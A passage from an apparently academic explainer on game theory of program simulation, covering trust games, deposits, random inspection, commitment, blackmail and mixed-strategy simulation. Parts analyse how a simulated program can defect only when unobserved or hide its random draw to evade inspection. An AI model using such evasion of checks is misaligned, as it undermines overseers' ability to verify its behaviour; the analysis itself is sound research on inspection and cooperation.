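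In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) examines the same trade-off in criminal law, treating offenders as people who weigh the gains from a crime against the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Catching offenders takes police, judges and juries. If offenders are risk-neutral, only the product of probability and punishment matters to them, so the state can halve the probability, double the punishment, and have the same amount of crime with a smaller police force. Repeating this step pushes the probability towards zero. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a rare but severe punishment deters them more than a frequent mild one with the same average.

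Relying on rare but severe punishment fails if offenders like risk. They discount the rare punishment, so the state does better with a moderate probability and a moderate punishment. Becker thought this case realistic. Judges commonly hold that the certainty of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment, and statistical studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually found the same. In Becker's model, this pattern implies that offenders prefer risk.

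For programs, the deterrence condition holds whatever the players' attitude to risk, because payoffs in game theory already include it. But K then measures how bad the punishment is for Bobble, which need not be proportional to the dollar amount. A company that likes to gamble might consider a $200,000 deposit much less than twice as bad as a $100,000 one.

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) found a similar trade-off in private contracts. One person has an uncertain income that the other can verify only at a cost, and they agree in advance on payments and checks. If checks cannot be random, the best contract resembles a loan. The borrower pays a fixed sum in good times, and the lender checks only when the borrower reports a bad result, as in a bankruptcy.

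Townsend then showed, with an example of two possible incomes, that random checks can do better. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a business earns 100 in a good year and 20 in a bad one, and owes its backer 60 or 10 accordingly. After a good year, an honest report leaves the owner with 40. Falsely reporting a bad year leaves 90 if the backer doesn't check and nothing if the backer does. If the backer checks every report of a bad year, honesty leaves the owner 40 better off than lying, far more than necessary. A risk-neutral owner stays honest as long as the backer randomly checks at least five in nine of these reports, because (90 − 40)/90 = 5/9, so the other four checks are unnecessary.

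Townsend also suggested that if the punishment could be severe enough, the probability of a check could fall almost to zero, and the outcome would be nearly as good as if checking were free. The probability would have to stay above zero, because without any checks nothing discourages lying. Becker and Townsend thus reach the bottom row of the table by different arguments.

In practice, K is limited because a company cannot lose more than it owns. At a fee of 40, Alice needs a deposit of more than 50 to make any surplus. A developer who can abandon one company and start another may have almost nothing at stake.

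Rewards can help with this limit. Economists working on tax audits found that, in very general circumstances, the authority should audit some returns at random and reward taxpayers found to have told the truth. As an illustration in the trust game, suppose Bobble pays Alice 50 before the deal. Her program simulates half the time and pays Bobble 100 whenever it finds the assistant honest. An honest Bobble averages 25 − 50 + 50 = 25. If its assistant defects, Bobble ends up with 100 or −50, which also averages 25. Alice averages 25 + 50 − 50 − 20 = 5. The result is the same as with a deposit of 100, but Bobble never has more than 50 at risk. With an ordinary deposit of 50, Alice would have to simulate five times in eight and would be left with no surplus.

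### Why Alice might not carry out the plan

Keeping her word is expensive for Alice under the reward scheme, since each simulation of an honest assistant costs her 140. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* describes a related difficulty for a firm that pays workers to label images and monitors them by comparing their answers. The best contract monitors with an arbitrarily small probability if the firm can commit to revealing the other workers' answers truthfully, but that probability must stay clearly above zero if the firm can hide them. A simulator can therefore check less often if it is more firmly committed to keeping its word.

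Even without rewards, Alice would rather save the fee once Bobble has submitted an honest assistant. Von Stengel notes that an inspector who cannot commit would stop inspecting at this point. Publishing her program helps Alice only if Bobble believes she will run that program. Kovařík and colleagues worry that the simulated player might hand over fake code or change it after sharing it, but a simulator can do the same.

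The deterrence condition limits how much Bobble can doubt that Alice is running her published program. If he thinks there is a ten percent chance that she has secretly replaced it with one that never simulates, then with K at zero the published simulation rate must rise from 5/6 to about 93 percent. At a fee of 7, this lowers her average payoff from about 19.2 to 18.5. If the chance is above one in six, no rate is high enough, because even constant simulation by the published program would leave the overall rate below 5/6. With a deposit of 100, deterrence remains possible up to a chance of one half, although the extra simulation may cost more than Alice can afford.

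Alice may also not want to retaliate once she has seen that the assistant would defect. Walking out already protects her savings, while destroying Bobble's deposit brings her nothing and might involve her in a lawsuit, so if the choice were still hers she would leave the deposit alone. In the simulation games of Kovařík and colleagues, the simulator always best-responds, which excludes such punishments. The rows of the table with a deposit require a program that will carry out the punishment even though its owner would rather not.

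If deterrence works perfectly, Alice never has to retaliate, so the cost of retaliating doesn't matter. For the same reason, von Stengel's result holds however much the inspector loses from a detected violation. The cost of retaliating does matter when some opponents defect regardless of the threat. Suppose that two assistants in a hundred have a bug that makes them defect, and that destroying a deposit costs Alice 100 in legal fees. If simulation costs 40 and she simulates half the time, then on average she earns 24.5 from the honest assistants, loses 1 to theft and 1 to legal fees, and spends 20 on simulation. Her surplus falls from 5 to 2.5.

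Becker distinguishes punishments by this kind of cost. A fine costs society little beyond the expense of collecting it, because one side receives what the other pays. Prison harms the offender and also costs taxpayers money. If Bobble's deposit went to Alice, she would gain by retaliating, so her threat would be credible without a commitment. But she would also have a reason to accuse honest assistants, so someone else would have to confirm what the simulation showed. She could also accuse honest assistants by mistake. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) examines a similar problem, in which inspectors sometimes raise false alarms.

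### A coin that both players can trust

Bobble must be unable to predict the random draw but confident that the odds are as published, and these requirements are hard to meet together. If Alice's program used a random-number generator whose starting value appeared in the published code, Bobble could work out which deals the program would simulate and have the assistant cooperate only in those. If Alice instead made the draw in secret, she could report every time that it came out against simulating, and Bobble could not prove otherwise.

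The older models assume a suitable randomizing device. Von Stengel's inspector uses a roulette wheel or something similar that produces a verifiable probability, and Townsend's parties share an urn whose odds both know. Two programs have to arrange such a device themselves. One option is a public lottery held after Bobble has submitted the assistant's code, so that everyone can check the result but nobody knows it in time to rewrite the code. The assistant must not be able to see the result while it runs, or it could look up whether Alice is simulating this deal and behave accordingly.

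Over many deals, Bobble can also compare the odds of simulation with how often Alice's program actually simulated, if Alice shows it receipts. If the program really simulates half the time, the chance of fewer than 40 simulations in 100 deals is less than 2%. So few simulations would give Bobble good reason to think that the true rate was lower, and to have the assistant start defecting.

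## Who gains and who loses when one player can simulate the other?

In the trust game, Alice and the assistant, Bobble, both do better once Alice can simulate Bobble, even if she keeps her simulation rate private. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation can help both players in a class of games, but also construct games in which it hurts one player or both. In all of these games, the simulator decides in private whether to pay the fee and then best-responds to what the simulation shows.

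### Games in which trust is the only obstacle

A generalized trust game is one in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player committed to an action first. The trust game qualifies, but the prisoner's dilemma does not, because committing first gains nothing there.

Every generalized trust game has an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every original equilibrium, provided the fee is low enough. The theorem also assumes that whenever the simulator has two equally good responses, the simulated player does not care which one she picks. The proof builds this equilibrium from a baseline pair of actions and a rare deviation. In the baseline pair, the simulated player takes the action he would commit to, and the simulator plays her best response. In the trust game, he is honest and she trusts him, and the deviation is theft.

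1. The baseline pair can't be an equilibrium of the original game, because both players prefer it to every original equilibrium. The simulator is already best-responding, so it must be the simulated player who can gain by deviating.
2. He gains only if the simulator doesn't see the deviation. If she sees it, he gets less than he would from the baseline action, which is by definition the best one to commit to openly. Some simulation rate therefore makes him indifferent between the two.
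3. The simulator's baseline action is a poor response to the deviation. If it were a best response, the simulated player would get as much from deviating in the open as in secret, and he would have committed to the deviation instead. Knowing about the deviation is therefore worth something to the simulator, and he can deviate just often enough to make the value of information equal the fee.
4. The probability of the deviation is proportional to the fee. As the fee approaches zero, the players' payoffs approach those of the baseline pair, which are better for both than any original equilibrium.

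The theorem doesn't specify how low the fee must be. In the trust game, any fee below 20 will do.

When there are several equally good ways to cooperate, the simulator may simulate every time. In a variant of the trust game, the assistant can cooperate in two ways, Alice has to prepare for the right one, and a mismatch costs each side 999. If Bobble picks between the two at random, Alice averages (25 − 999)/2 = −487 by trusting him without simulating, but gets 18 by simulating at a fee of 7. She always simulates, so Bobble never has the assistant steal. In the original game, Alice simulated only because of the risk of theft, but here she needs to know how the assistant will cooperate.

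Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, reached a related result for predictions that are free but sometimes wrong. They considered the 57 distinct games in which each player has two actions, ranks the four outcomes without ties, and disagrees with the other about which is best. In eight of these games, a good enough predictor can bring about a cooperative outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game. In three of the eight, as in the trust game, the only equilibrium is worse for both players than cooperation. If payoffs run from 1 for the worst outcome to 4 for the best, the predictor in these three games must be right more than three-quarters of the time.

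### One player's gain at the other's expense

In a zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Suppose Alice and Bob, the simulated player from here on, each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, Bob pays Alice 1, and otherwise she pays him 1. Without simulation, Bob picks at random and Alice averages −0.8. If she can simulate him for a fee of 0.5, she matches his number every time and keeps 0.5, while he loses 1. Simulation therefore leaves her 1.3 better off and him 1.8 worse off, and the difference is the fee. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, simulation never hurts the simulator and never helps the simulated player, whatever the fee.

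Simulation can also hurt the simulating player. In one commitment game, Alice chooses a row and Bob chooses a column, with Alice's payoffs listed first.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better by playing left whatever Alice does, so she plays down. She gets 2 and he gets 1. If Alice is certain to see his choice, Bob plays right instead. Her best response is then up, which gives her 1 and Bob 2.

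Suppose someone pays Alice 0.2 to simulate, so that Bob can count on her doing it. She ends up with 1.2, compared with 2 if she had been unable to simulate. She can refuse the money, but once Bob has submitted his program, refusing would leave her with less.

If simulation costs Alice 0.2 instead, the original equilibrium survives, because she has nothing to learn if she is sure that Bob will play left. But there is also a second equilibrium, in which Bob plays right nine times in ten, and Alice simulates half the time and otherwise plays up. She averages 0.9 and he averages 2. Having the option to simulate can therefore reduce Alice's payoff by more than half, even when simulation is costly.

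### Games in which both players lose

Bob may cooperate only if he can keep something secret. In another game by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice invites Bob to join her in a startup. If he accepts, each earns 100, and Bob protects his share with a four-letter password. Alice can leave his money alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess raises her payoff to 200 and leaves Bob with −10. A wrong guess sends her to jail, which gives her −999 and Bob 123.

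There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation Alice doesn't guess, and the startup goes ahead. If she can simulate Bob for free, she learns the password and takes the money. Bob foresees this and turns her down, and both get nothing. (Learning only that Bob draws the password at random would not help her.)

Up to a fee of 100, Alice does better when the fee for simulating Bob is higher, because it makes her less of a threat to him. Suppose she has to decide whether to simulate before she knows if Bob has accepted. At a fee of 20, Bob accepts one time in five in equilibrium, and Alice simulates ten times in eleven. She averages 20 whether she simulates (0.2 × 200 − 20) or stays honest (0.2 × 100), and Bob averages 0. At a fee of 80, he accepts four times in five and she averages 80. Above 100, the fee exceeds what she could gain by stealing, so Bob always accepts and each gets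 100.

Simulation can thus deter Bob from cheating and also tempt Alice to cheat. Kovařík and colleagues combine these effects in a game where both players want the fee to be neither very low nor very high. If either player walks out, both get nothing. If both stay, Bob chooses between the startup and a guessing game with stakes of 150. Alice always wins the guessing game if she simulates, but almost never wins otherwise because there are so many possible numbers. If she simulates and Bob has chosen the startup, she steals his money and gets 200, while he loses an amount small enough to treat as zero.

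When simulation is impossible, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out. When simulation is free, Alice would beat him in the guessing game and steal from him in the startup, so Bob walks out. At a fee of 101, stealing costs Alice slightly more than the 100 she would gain, but simulating is still worthwhile if she suspects Bob of choosing the guessing game. In equilibrium, Alice simulates one time in four and Bob chooses the guessing game one time in 200. Their average payoffs are 98.75 for Alice and 75 for Bob. With these payoffs, such an equilibrium exists at any fee between 100 and 180.

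Bob loses 25 on average because Alice robs him whenever she simulates and finds that he has chosen the startup. As Kovařík and colleagues note, he would do better if the guessing game were riskier for him. If Bob lost 350 instead of 150 when caught in that game, Alice would need to simulate only one time in eight, and he would average 87.5. As with the deposits in the trust game, a harsher penalty allows less simulation, which here benefits the simulated player because each simulation exposes him to theft.

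### Chicken and the danger of looking

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Brams and Kilgour rank the outcomes from 1 to 4, and the ranks can serve as payoffs here.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Alice drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without simulation, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight half the time and gets an average payoff of 2.5.

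If someone subsidises simulation, Bob is again the first mover, and he submits a program that drives straight. Alice sees this and swerves, because a crash would be worse for her. She gets 2 plus the subsidy, and the equilibrium in which she got 4 no longer exists. In the traditional story, a driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches. A program that always drives straight has the same effect if the other player is sure to look at it.

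The subsidy leaves Alice 2 worse off if the players would otherwise have settled on her favourite equilibrium, and 0.5 worse off if they would have randomised. If Bob would have won anyway, she loses nothing and keeps the subsidy. Kovařík and colleagues say that in games of this general kind, both players do worse in the mixed equilibrium than in either pure one. This is true of Battle of the Sexes, but not of Chicken with these payoffs. In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Suppose each gets 2 at their own favourite event, 1 at the other's, and nothing if they go separately. In the mixed equilibrium, they average two-thirds each. With subsidised simulation, Bob would choose his favourite event and Alice would follow, so she would get 1, more than if they had randomised.

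Alice is in less danger when simulating Bob is costly. Every pure equilibrium of the original game then remains an equilibrium, as in the commitment game, so she can still drive straight without simulating Bob while he swerves. But if Bob expects her to simulate him anyway, he will drive straight.

The political scientist Steven Brams calls this problem the paradox of omniscience. A player who can predict the other perfectly may do worse than the other if the other knows about this ability. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds the problem in Chicken and five others of the 78 distinct games in which each player has two actions and ranks the outcomes without ties. He proposes to resolve it by changing the rules so that players can respond to each other's moves after their first choices. *Game theory and omniscience* disputes this and argues that the paradox has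 no resolution in ordinary games where each player chooses once.

Bob can do better by driving straight even if Alice acts on imperfect predictions. By Brams and Kilgour's method, with the payoffs above, her predictions need to be right more than half the time. If a crash were worth −20 to him instead of 1, they would need to be right more than 92 percent of the time.

Threats work in much the same way. Suppose Bob can send Alice a program that will destroy her files unless she pays him 10. Losing the files would cost her 50, and carrying out the threat would cost Bob 1. If Alice simulates the program and best-responds, she pays, so Bob gains by sending it. If Bob knows that she will neither look at such programs nor pay, he doesn't send one, because he would only lose 1.

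If Alice simulates her opponent and always best-responds, she walks out on a thief and gives in to a blackmailer, because in each case that loses her the least given what she has seen. She could instead publish a program that walks out on thieves but refuses to pay blackmailers, even after simulating them. She would then have to commit to losing her files if a blackmailer carried out the threat.

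### When refusing to look is an advantage

Someone who can't commit to resisting a threat may do better by not hearing it. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a collection of quotations from Schelling's book, describes a business that hands the debts it is owed to a collecting agency and can then no longer hear the debtors' pleas or threats. In another of Schelling's examples, a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim, because it makes paying worse than resisting.

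In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people understand the advantage of not seeing an opponent's move. Two players divided 100 points by each demanding a share. If the demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing. The first player made a demand, and the second chose in advance whether to see it before making their own.

When two players divide 100 and the second simulates the first, the second can be exploited. The first demands 99, and the second does better by taking the remaining 1 than by getting nothing. If the second player has openly refused to simulate, the first can no longer count on this, and an equal split is the natural outcome. The refusal helps only if the first player knows about it, because a secret decision can't affect the first player's demand. When the decision is secret, the second player does better to simulate and adjust.

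The participants gradually learned this. When the first player could see the decision, fewer than 40 percent of second players at first refused to look, but more than 85 percent refused towards the end of the 15 rounds. When the decision was secret, an average of 18 percent refused. Most people looked from the beginning when looking was the right choice, but they took longer to learn that having information could leave them worse off.

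In an open-source game, Alice can make her refusal to simulate visible by publishing a program that never simulates. This protects her only if she also doesn't examine Bob's program before choosing her own. If Bob knows that she will read his code and write hers to suit it, he can still submit a program that drives straight, and she will submit one that swerves.

### What a designer can work out in advance

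Kovařík and colleagues show that in some games it is easy to work out beforehand whether letting one program simulate another will help, while in others it is very hard.

Finding every equilibrium is easy when simulation is cheap and payoffs are generic. Simulation is cheap if the fee lies between zero and the first breakpoint above it, and payoffs are generic if they have no ties or special coincidences, as if drawn at random. In this case, the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of entries in the payoff table, because each equilibrium either involves no randomising or has the simple form used in the proof of the theorem. In that form, the simulator randomises between simulating and one other action, and the simulated player randomises between a baseline action and one deviation. If each player has 1,000 actions, the table has a million entries, but at most 2,000 combinations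 of baseline pair and deviation need checking. In a general game, players may randomise over any set of actions, and even with 20 actions, each player has about a million such sets.

The designer can first find the simulator's best response to each of the simulated player's actions, and then find the action the simulated player would choose if the simulator were certain to see it. In a generic game, there is always an equilibrium close to the resulting outcome when the simulation cost is low. If the outcome is already an equilibrium, it remains one. Otherwise, the proof shows how to construct an equilibrium near it. The designer can then compare the outcome's payoffs with what the players get now. In the commitment game, the outcome gives Alice 1 and Bob 2, so simulation may leave Alice worse off. This comparison can't show which equilibrium the players will reach.

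When payoffs are not generic, finding the equilibria of a simulation game can be as hard as finding those of any ordinary game. Kovařík and colleagues prove this by placing an arbitrary game inside a trust game. If Alice trusts Bob without simulating him and he defects, the two play the inner game. Alice's simulation rate depends on how much Bob gains from such a defection, and finding this out requires solving the inner game. The payoffs of the combined game contain ties because the players' plans for the inner game make no difference when Bob cooperates. Such ties are common in games with several stages, where some plans are never used.

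It is also co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every original one. A method that always decided this quickly would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The difficulty comes from comparing the new equilibrium with all the old ones. In the proof, simulation guarantees Alice a certain payoff, which counts as an improvement only if no equilibrium of a given game would have given her more. Computer scientists already knew that searching for an equilibrium that gives a player more than a set payoff is hard in general. The result concerns the hardest cases, so a designer may still be able to analyse a particular game, especially a small one.

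The password game falls outside the easy case because all the passwords are equally good and Bob protects himself by choosing one at random. Its full table would also have more than 200 billion entries, since Alice and Bob can each pick any of 456,976 passwords. A designer would have to treat the passwords as interchangeable and reason about the game directly, as in the calculation above.

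## What if a simulation reveals the odds but not the action?

So far, when Alice has simulated Bob's program, she has learned exactly what it will do. Bob can prevent this by giving the program a source of randomness that she can't reproduce, such as a device that generates random numbers from physical noise. Alice can then learn how likely the program is to cooperate, but not whether it will. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) call this mixed-strategy simulation, as opposed to pure-strategy simulation, which also predicts the random draw.

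Alice might learn the odds by reading the code or by running it many times. A program that defects one time in six has less than a 3 percent chance of never defecting in 20 independent runs, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that such an agent's chance of going undetected falls exponentially with the number of tests. The model leaves out this sampling and has Alice pay the fee once, learn the exact probabilities and play her best response. If two responses are equally good for her, she picks the one Bob prefers.

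### Randomising inside a program or between programs

In rock-paper-scissors, mixed-strategy simulation is useless against a robot that draws each move at random. Suppose Bob instead builds three robots, one for each move, and picks one at random before the game. Alice faces the same odds if she doesn't simulate, but either kind of simulation reveals the move because Bob has already made the random choice.

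He can also mix the two robots, for example by sending the randomising one 30 percent of the time and the one that always plays rock 70 percent. Rock then comes up 80 percent of the time overall. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, Alice averages 0.7 by playing paper without simulating. With mixed-strategy simulation, she wins whenever she finds the rock robot and breaks even on average against the other, so she still averages 0.7 and gains nothing from the information. With pure-strategy simulation, she always wins and averages 1.

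If Bob always submits the same program in equilibrium, Alice can work out its odds without simulating it. Morgan and Várdy used the same reasoning to explain why nobody pays to observe a predictable effort in a contest. Every equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium when mixed-strategy simulation becomes available, whatever the fee. Pure-strategy simulation can destroy equilibria, as it did in the game where Alice had to match Bob's number. Mixed-strategy simulation is worth paying for only if Bob chooses at random between programs with different odds.

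### Why Alice stops looking in the trust game

In the 2024 paper's trust game, Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 for an investment that will earn $40,000. If she trusts his program and it cooperates, each gains $20,000. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses $100,000 and he gains $100,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Simulating his program costs her $2,000.

With pure-strategy simulation, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice simulates 80 percent of the time and the program defects 2 percent of the time. Alice's average payoff is 17.6 and Bob's is 20. With mixed-strategy simulation, this cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

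1. Suppose Bob is about to submit a program that always cooperates. He does better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because Alice would still average 18.8 by trusting it and so would not walk out.
2. He can go further. At a cooperation rate of 85 percent, Alice averages 2 by trusting the program, which just covers her fee.
3. But by the time she sees the odds, she has already paid. The fee is a sunk cost, which she loses whether she stays or leaves, so she compares trusting with the zero she would get by walking out. She therefore trusts any program that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3 percent.
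4. Bob submits a program with exactly that rate. If Alice simulates it and trusts it, he averages 33.3, while she averages zero before the fee and −2 after it.
5. Alice foresees this and doesn't simulate. If she trusted blindly, Bob would submit a program that always defects, so she walks out.

No other program would save the deal. If a program cooperates more than 83.3 percent of the time, Bob gains by lowering its rate. If it cooperates less, Alice walks out when she simulates it, so he might as well have it always defect. That leaves two programs worth submitting, and Alice ends up with −2 if she simulates either one. Lowering the fee to one cent would not help, because she would still earn nothing to cover it.

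*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes being able to commit to a distribution over actions as an even stronger advantage than being able to commit to one action. If Alice were certain to look, this would raise Bob's payoff from 20 to 33.3. But he would take everything she could gain by looking, so she doesn't look, and he gets nothing.

Bob's best program also relies on Alice breaking a tie in his favour. At exactly 83.3 percent, she is indifferent between trusting and leaving, and if she leaves, his payoff drops from 33.3 to zero. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this is typical of commitments that involve randomising. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader (here Bob) has a single best commitment, and either it involves no randomising or the follower (Alice) has another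 equally good response that leaves the leader worse off.

A leader can usually avoid the tie by giving up a little of its payoff. With a program that cooperates 84 percent of the time, Bob would average 32.8, and Alice would strictly prefer to trust it, though only by 0.8. Bulinski and colleagues warn that a leader who stays this close to the tie can still lose heavily if the follower makes small mistakes, so Bob might leave a wider margin. If the margin were larger than the fee, Alice would still gain after paying to simulate this program, so simulating might become worthwhile again if she were a little unpredictable. This would fit Morgan and Vardy's finding that bounded rationality restores the value of commitment.

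### Trusting Bob with less

Cooperation can also return if Alice has a middle option between trusting Bob fully and walking out. Kovařík and colleagues suggest she could secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. This halves the profits from cooperation but reduces what Bob's program can steal.

| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
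| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

Without simulation, Alice still walks out in every equilibrium, because Bob does better by defecting at either level of trust.

Now suppose she simulates a program that defects with probability d. Full trust brings her 20 − 120 × d, and partial trust brings her 10 − 35 × d. The two are equal when

85 × d = 10,

so d is 10/85, or about 11.8 percent. If a program cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2 percent, Alice trusts it fully. Below that she switches to partial trust, and below about 71.4 percent she walks out.

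Bob no longer wants to go down to 83.3 percent, because he would lose Alice's full trust at 88.2 percent. At that point she still averages 5.9 before the simulation fee, which is enough to cover it. But she would average the same 5.9 by partially trusting this program without simulating it, so she also needs a reason to simulate. Bob gives her one by occasionally submitting a program that always defects.

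In equilibrium, Bob therefore chooses between cooperating with 88.2 percent probability and always defecting, while Alice either simulates him or trusts him partially without simulating. Kovařík and colleagues give a general formula for this equilibrium. The following illustration applies it at a fee of 2 and calculates the payoffs.

For Alice, simulating and partial trust bring the same amount against the main program, apart from the fee. Against the pure defector, simulating saves her 25. If Bob submits the defector with probability q, she is indifferent when

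25 × q = 2,

so q = 0.08.

For Bob, the main program averages 29.4 if Alice looks and trusts it fully, and 11.8 if she trusts it partially. The pure defector gets nothing if she looks and 25 if she doesn't. With a simulation rate of p, he is indifferent when

29.4 × p + 11.8 × (1 − p) = 25 × (1 − p),

so p = 9/29, or about 31 percent. Alice averages 0.92 × 5.88 − 2, or about 3.4, and Bob averages about 17.2. Both do better than by walking away.

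Neither player can gain by deviating. Bob's two programs have a combined defection rate of 18.8 percent, so Alice would lose 2.6 on average if she trusted fully without simulating. If she walked out, she would get nothing. For Bob, the table compares the two programs he uses with two others.

| Bob's program | Alice's response if she looks | Bob's payoff if she looks | Bob's payoff if she doesn't | Bob's average |
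|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Full trust | 20 | 10 | 13.1 |
| Cooperates 88.2% of the time | Full trust | 29.4 | 11.8 | 17.2 |
| Cooperates 71.4% of the time | Partial trust | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Always defects | Walks out | 0 | 25 | 17.2 |

He can ignore all other cooperation rates. Between two thresholds, Alice's response stays the same, so he always gains by defecting more until he reaches the next threshold.

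Simulating protects Alice from the program that always defects, but not from the main program's randomness. In 1,000 such deals, she simulates about 310 times. In about 286 of these she finds the main program and trusts it fully, but about 34 times it randomly defects and she loses the $100,000. In the other 25 or so she finds the defector and leaves. In the remaining 690 deals she trusts partially without simulating, and the program she faces defects in about 130 of them.

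With pure-strategy simulation at the same fee, this game has an equilibrium with payoffs of 17.6 for Alice and 20 for Bob. When Bob can hide the random draw, Alice averages about 14 less, and even Bob averages nearly 3 less.

Bob submits the pure defector with probability c/25, where c is the fee, so lowering the fee makes him submit it less often. As in the games with pure-strategy simulation, it doesn't make Alice simulate more. At a fee of 1, Alice averages 4.6, while Bob still averages 17.2. The equilibrium exists up to a fee of about 4.8, above which Alice would do better to walk out.

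### How a threshold shapes retaliation

Bob's program defects as often as it can without making Alice respond more harshly. In the trust game, her only harsher response is to walk out, which she does only when she has nothing left to gain from trusting him. If she can also trust him partially, she can reduce her trust earlier, while cooperation is still profitable for her. Partial trust is a credible punishment because it is her best response to a program that cooperates slightly less than 88.2 percent of the time. It also lets Alice reward Bob by simulating his program, because she trusts him fully only if she has seen that it cooperates often enough.

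A published program could instead set a stricter threshold in advance. In the trust game without partial trust, suppose Alice's program simulates Bob at a fixed rate, walks out if the simulation shows anything less than certain cooperation, and trusts him when it doesn't simulate. (This is an illustration, since Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice always best-responds.) The deterrence condition requires a simulation rate of (100 − 20)/100, or 80 percent. If the program simulates slightly more often than that, Bob always cooperates. At a fee of 2 per simulation, Alice averages about 18.4 and Bob gets 20. Bob then gains nothing from hidden randomness, but Alice's program has to walk out if it finds that he would cooperate with 99 percent probability, even though trusting him would earn her 18.8 on average.

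Such strictness also requires Alice to know the odds exactly. If she allows for error by accepting any program that cooperates at least 95 percent of the time, Bob will defect the full 5 percent of the time. A simulation rate of 76 percent is then enough to deter him from defecting more, but Alice's average falls to about 12.5 and his rises to 24.

### When having several levels of trust helps

Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation helps in a class of partial-trust games. Alice can walk out or choose among several levels of trust, and Bob can cooperate or defect. At each level, both players profit if Bob cooperates, but he gains more by defecting, which leaves Alice with a loss. More trust increases both players' profits when Bob cooperates, and increases Alice's loss and Bob's gain when he defects. If the fee is low enough and two further conditions hold, simulation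 adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game.

The first condition is that some lower level of trust offers Alice a better ratio of profit to possible loss than full trust does. She can already reduce her risk by tossing a coin to choose between full trust and walking out. She then gets an average of 10 if Bob cooperates and −50 if he defects, so a partial-trust option with the same payoffs would add nothing. With the option in the table above, she loses only 25 if Bob defects, so it meets the condition.

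The second condition is that Bob must earn enough from cooperating under full trust. Suppose the fee is 1 and Alice can also trust Bob with a very small sum. At this level, she gains 5 and he gets 4 if his program cooperates, while she loses 1 and he gets 6 if it defects. A program that defects five times in six would still receive the small sum when she looked, and it would usually defect when she trusted it partially without looking. Bob would average 17.28 with this program, just above the 17.24 he gets from his usual two, so the equilibrium would no longer hold. If he earned 25 instead of 20 from cooperating under full trust, he would prefer the usual programs again.

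Partial trust stops helping if Bob's program can respond to how much Alice trusts it. The program could then always defect when she trusts it partially, and cooperate 83.3 percent of the time when she trusts it fully. Alice would again average zero before the fee, so she would not pay to look.

The same holds whenever the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. The theorem assumes that Bob never chooses a response if another would be better for both players. His program can respond as harshly as possible to all of Alice's moves but one, and respond to that one so that she gets only what she could have guaranteed herself without simulating. She then has no reason to pay the fee. Alice may find it hard to hide her move in an open-source game, because Bob's program might work it out by reading hers.

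### When trust also requires coordination

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when Alice needs to know which of several joint projects Bob has chosen. In one of the 2024 paper's games, the two players choose between two projects or opt out. Anyone who opts out gets 1, and players who choose different projects get nothing. If they choose the same project, Alice can trust Bob or leave. If she trusts him and he cooperates, each gets 20. If she trusts him and he defects, she loses 99 and he gets 40. If she leaves, she gets 10 in one project or 9 in the other, and he loses 99. Without simulation, both opt out, because Bob would defect in either project and so Alice would leave.

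With simulation, Bob usually chooses the project that is better for Alice and defects there 8.4 percent of the time, which makes trusting him worth exactly 10 to her. Occasionally he chooses the other project, where he can defect 9.2 percent of the time. Alice either simulates to learn which project he chose, or skips the simulation, picks the project she prefers and trusts him. Bob again defects as often as he can without losing her trust, but this now leaves her with 10 instead of nothing, so she can pay the fee.

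For example, at a fee of 2, Bob chooses his own favourite two times in nine and Alice simulates 129 times in 130. Bob's favourite gives him only slightly more than Alice's does, and only if she simulates and follows him, so he would stop choosing it if she simulated any less often. Alice averages 7.8 and Bob averages 21.7, compared with 1 each without simulation.

The general theorem requires that the two players prefer different projects and that Bob loses enough when Alice leaves. Kovařík and colleagues note that this equilibrium, unlike the one with partial trust, is not evolutionarily stable. If Bob switched projects slightly too often, Alice would start simulating every time. Bob would then always choose his own favourite, so Alice would have nothing to learn from simulating and would stop. Without simulation, both would return to opting out.

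If trust is not an issue, simulation helps less. In Battle of the Sexes with the payoffs used earlier, there is an equilibrium at a fee of 0.1 in which Bob goes to Alice's favourite event nine times in ten and Alice simulates half the time. She averages 1.8 and he averages 1, compared with two-thirds each when both randomise without simulation. But they could do slightly better without simulation by settling on her favourite.

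### When it is better not to see the action

Alice can benefit from learning less about Bob if he has something to protect. In the password game, Bob stayed away when Alice could predict him fully, but mixed-strategy simulation would show her only that he had drawn the password at random.

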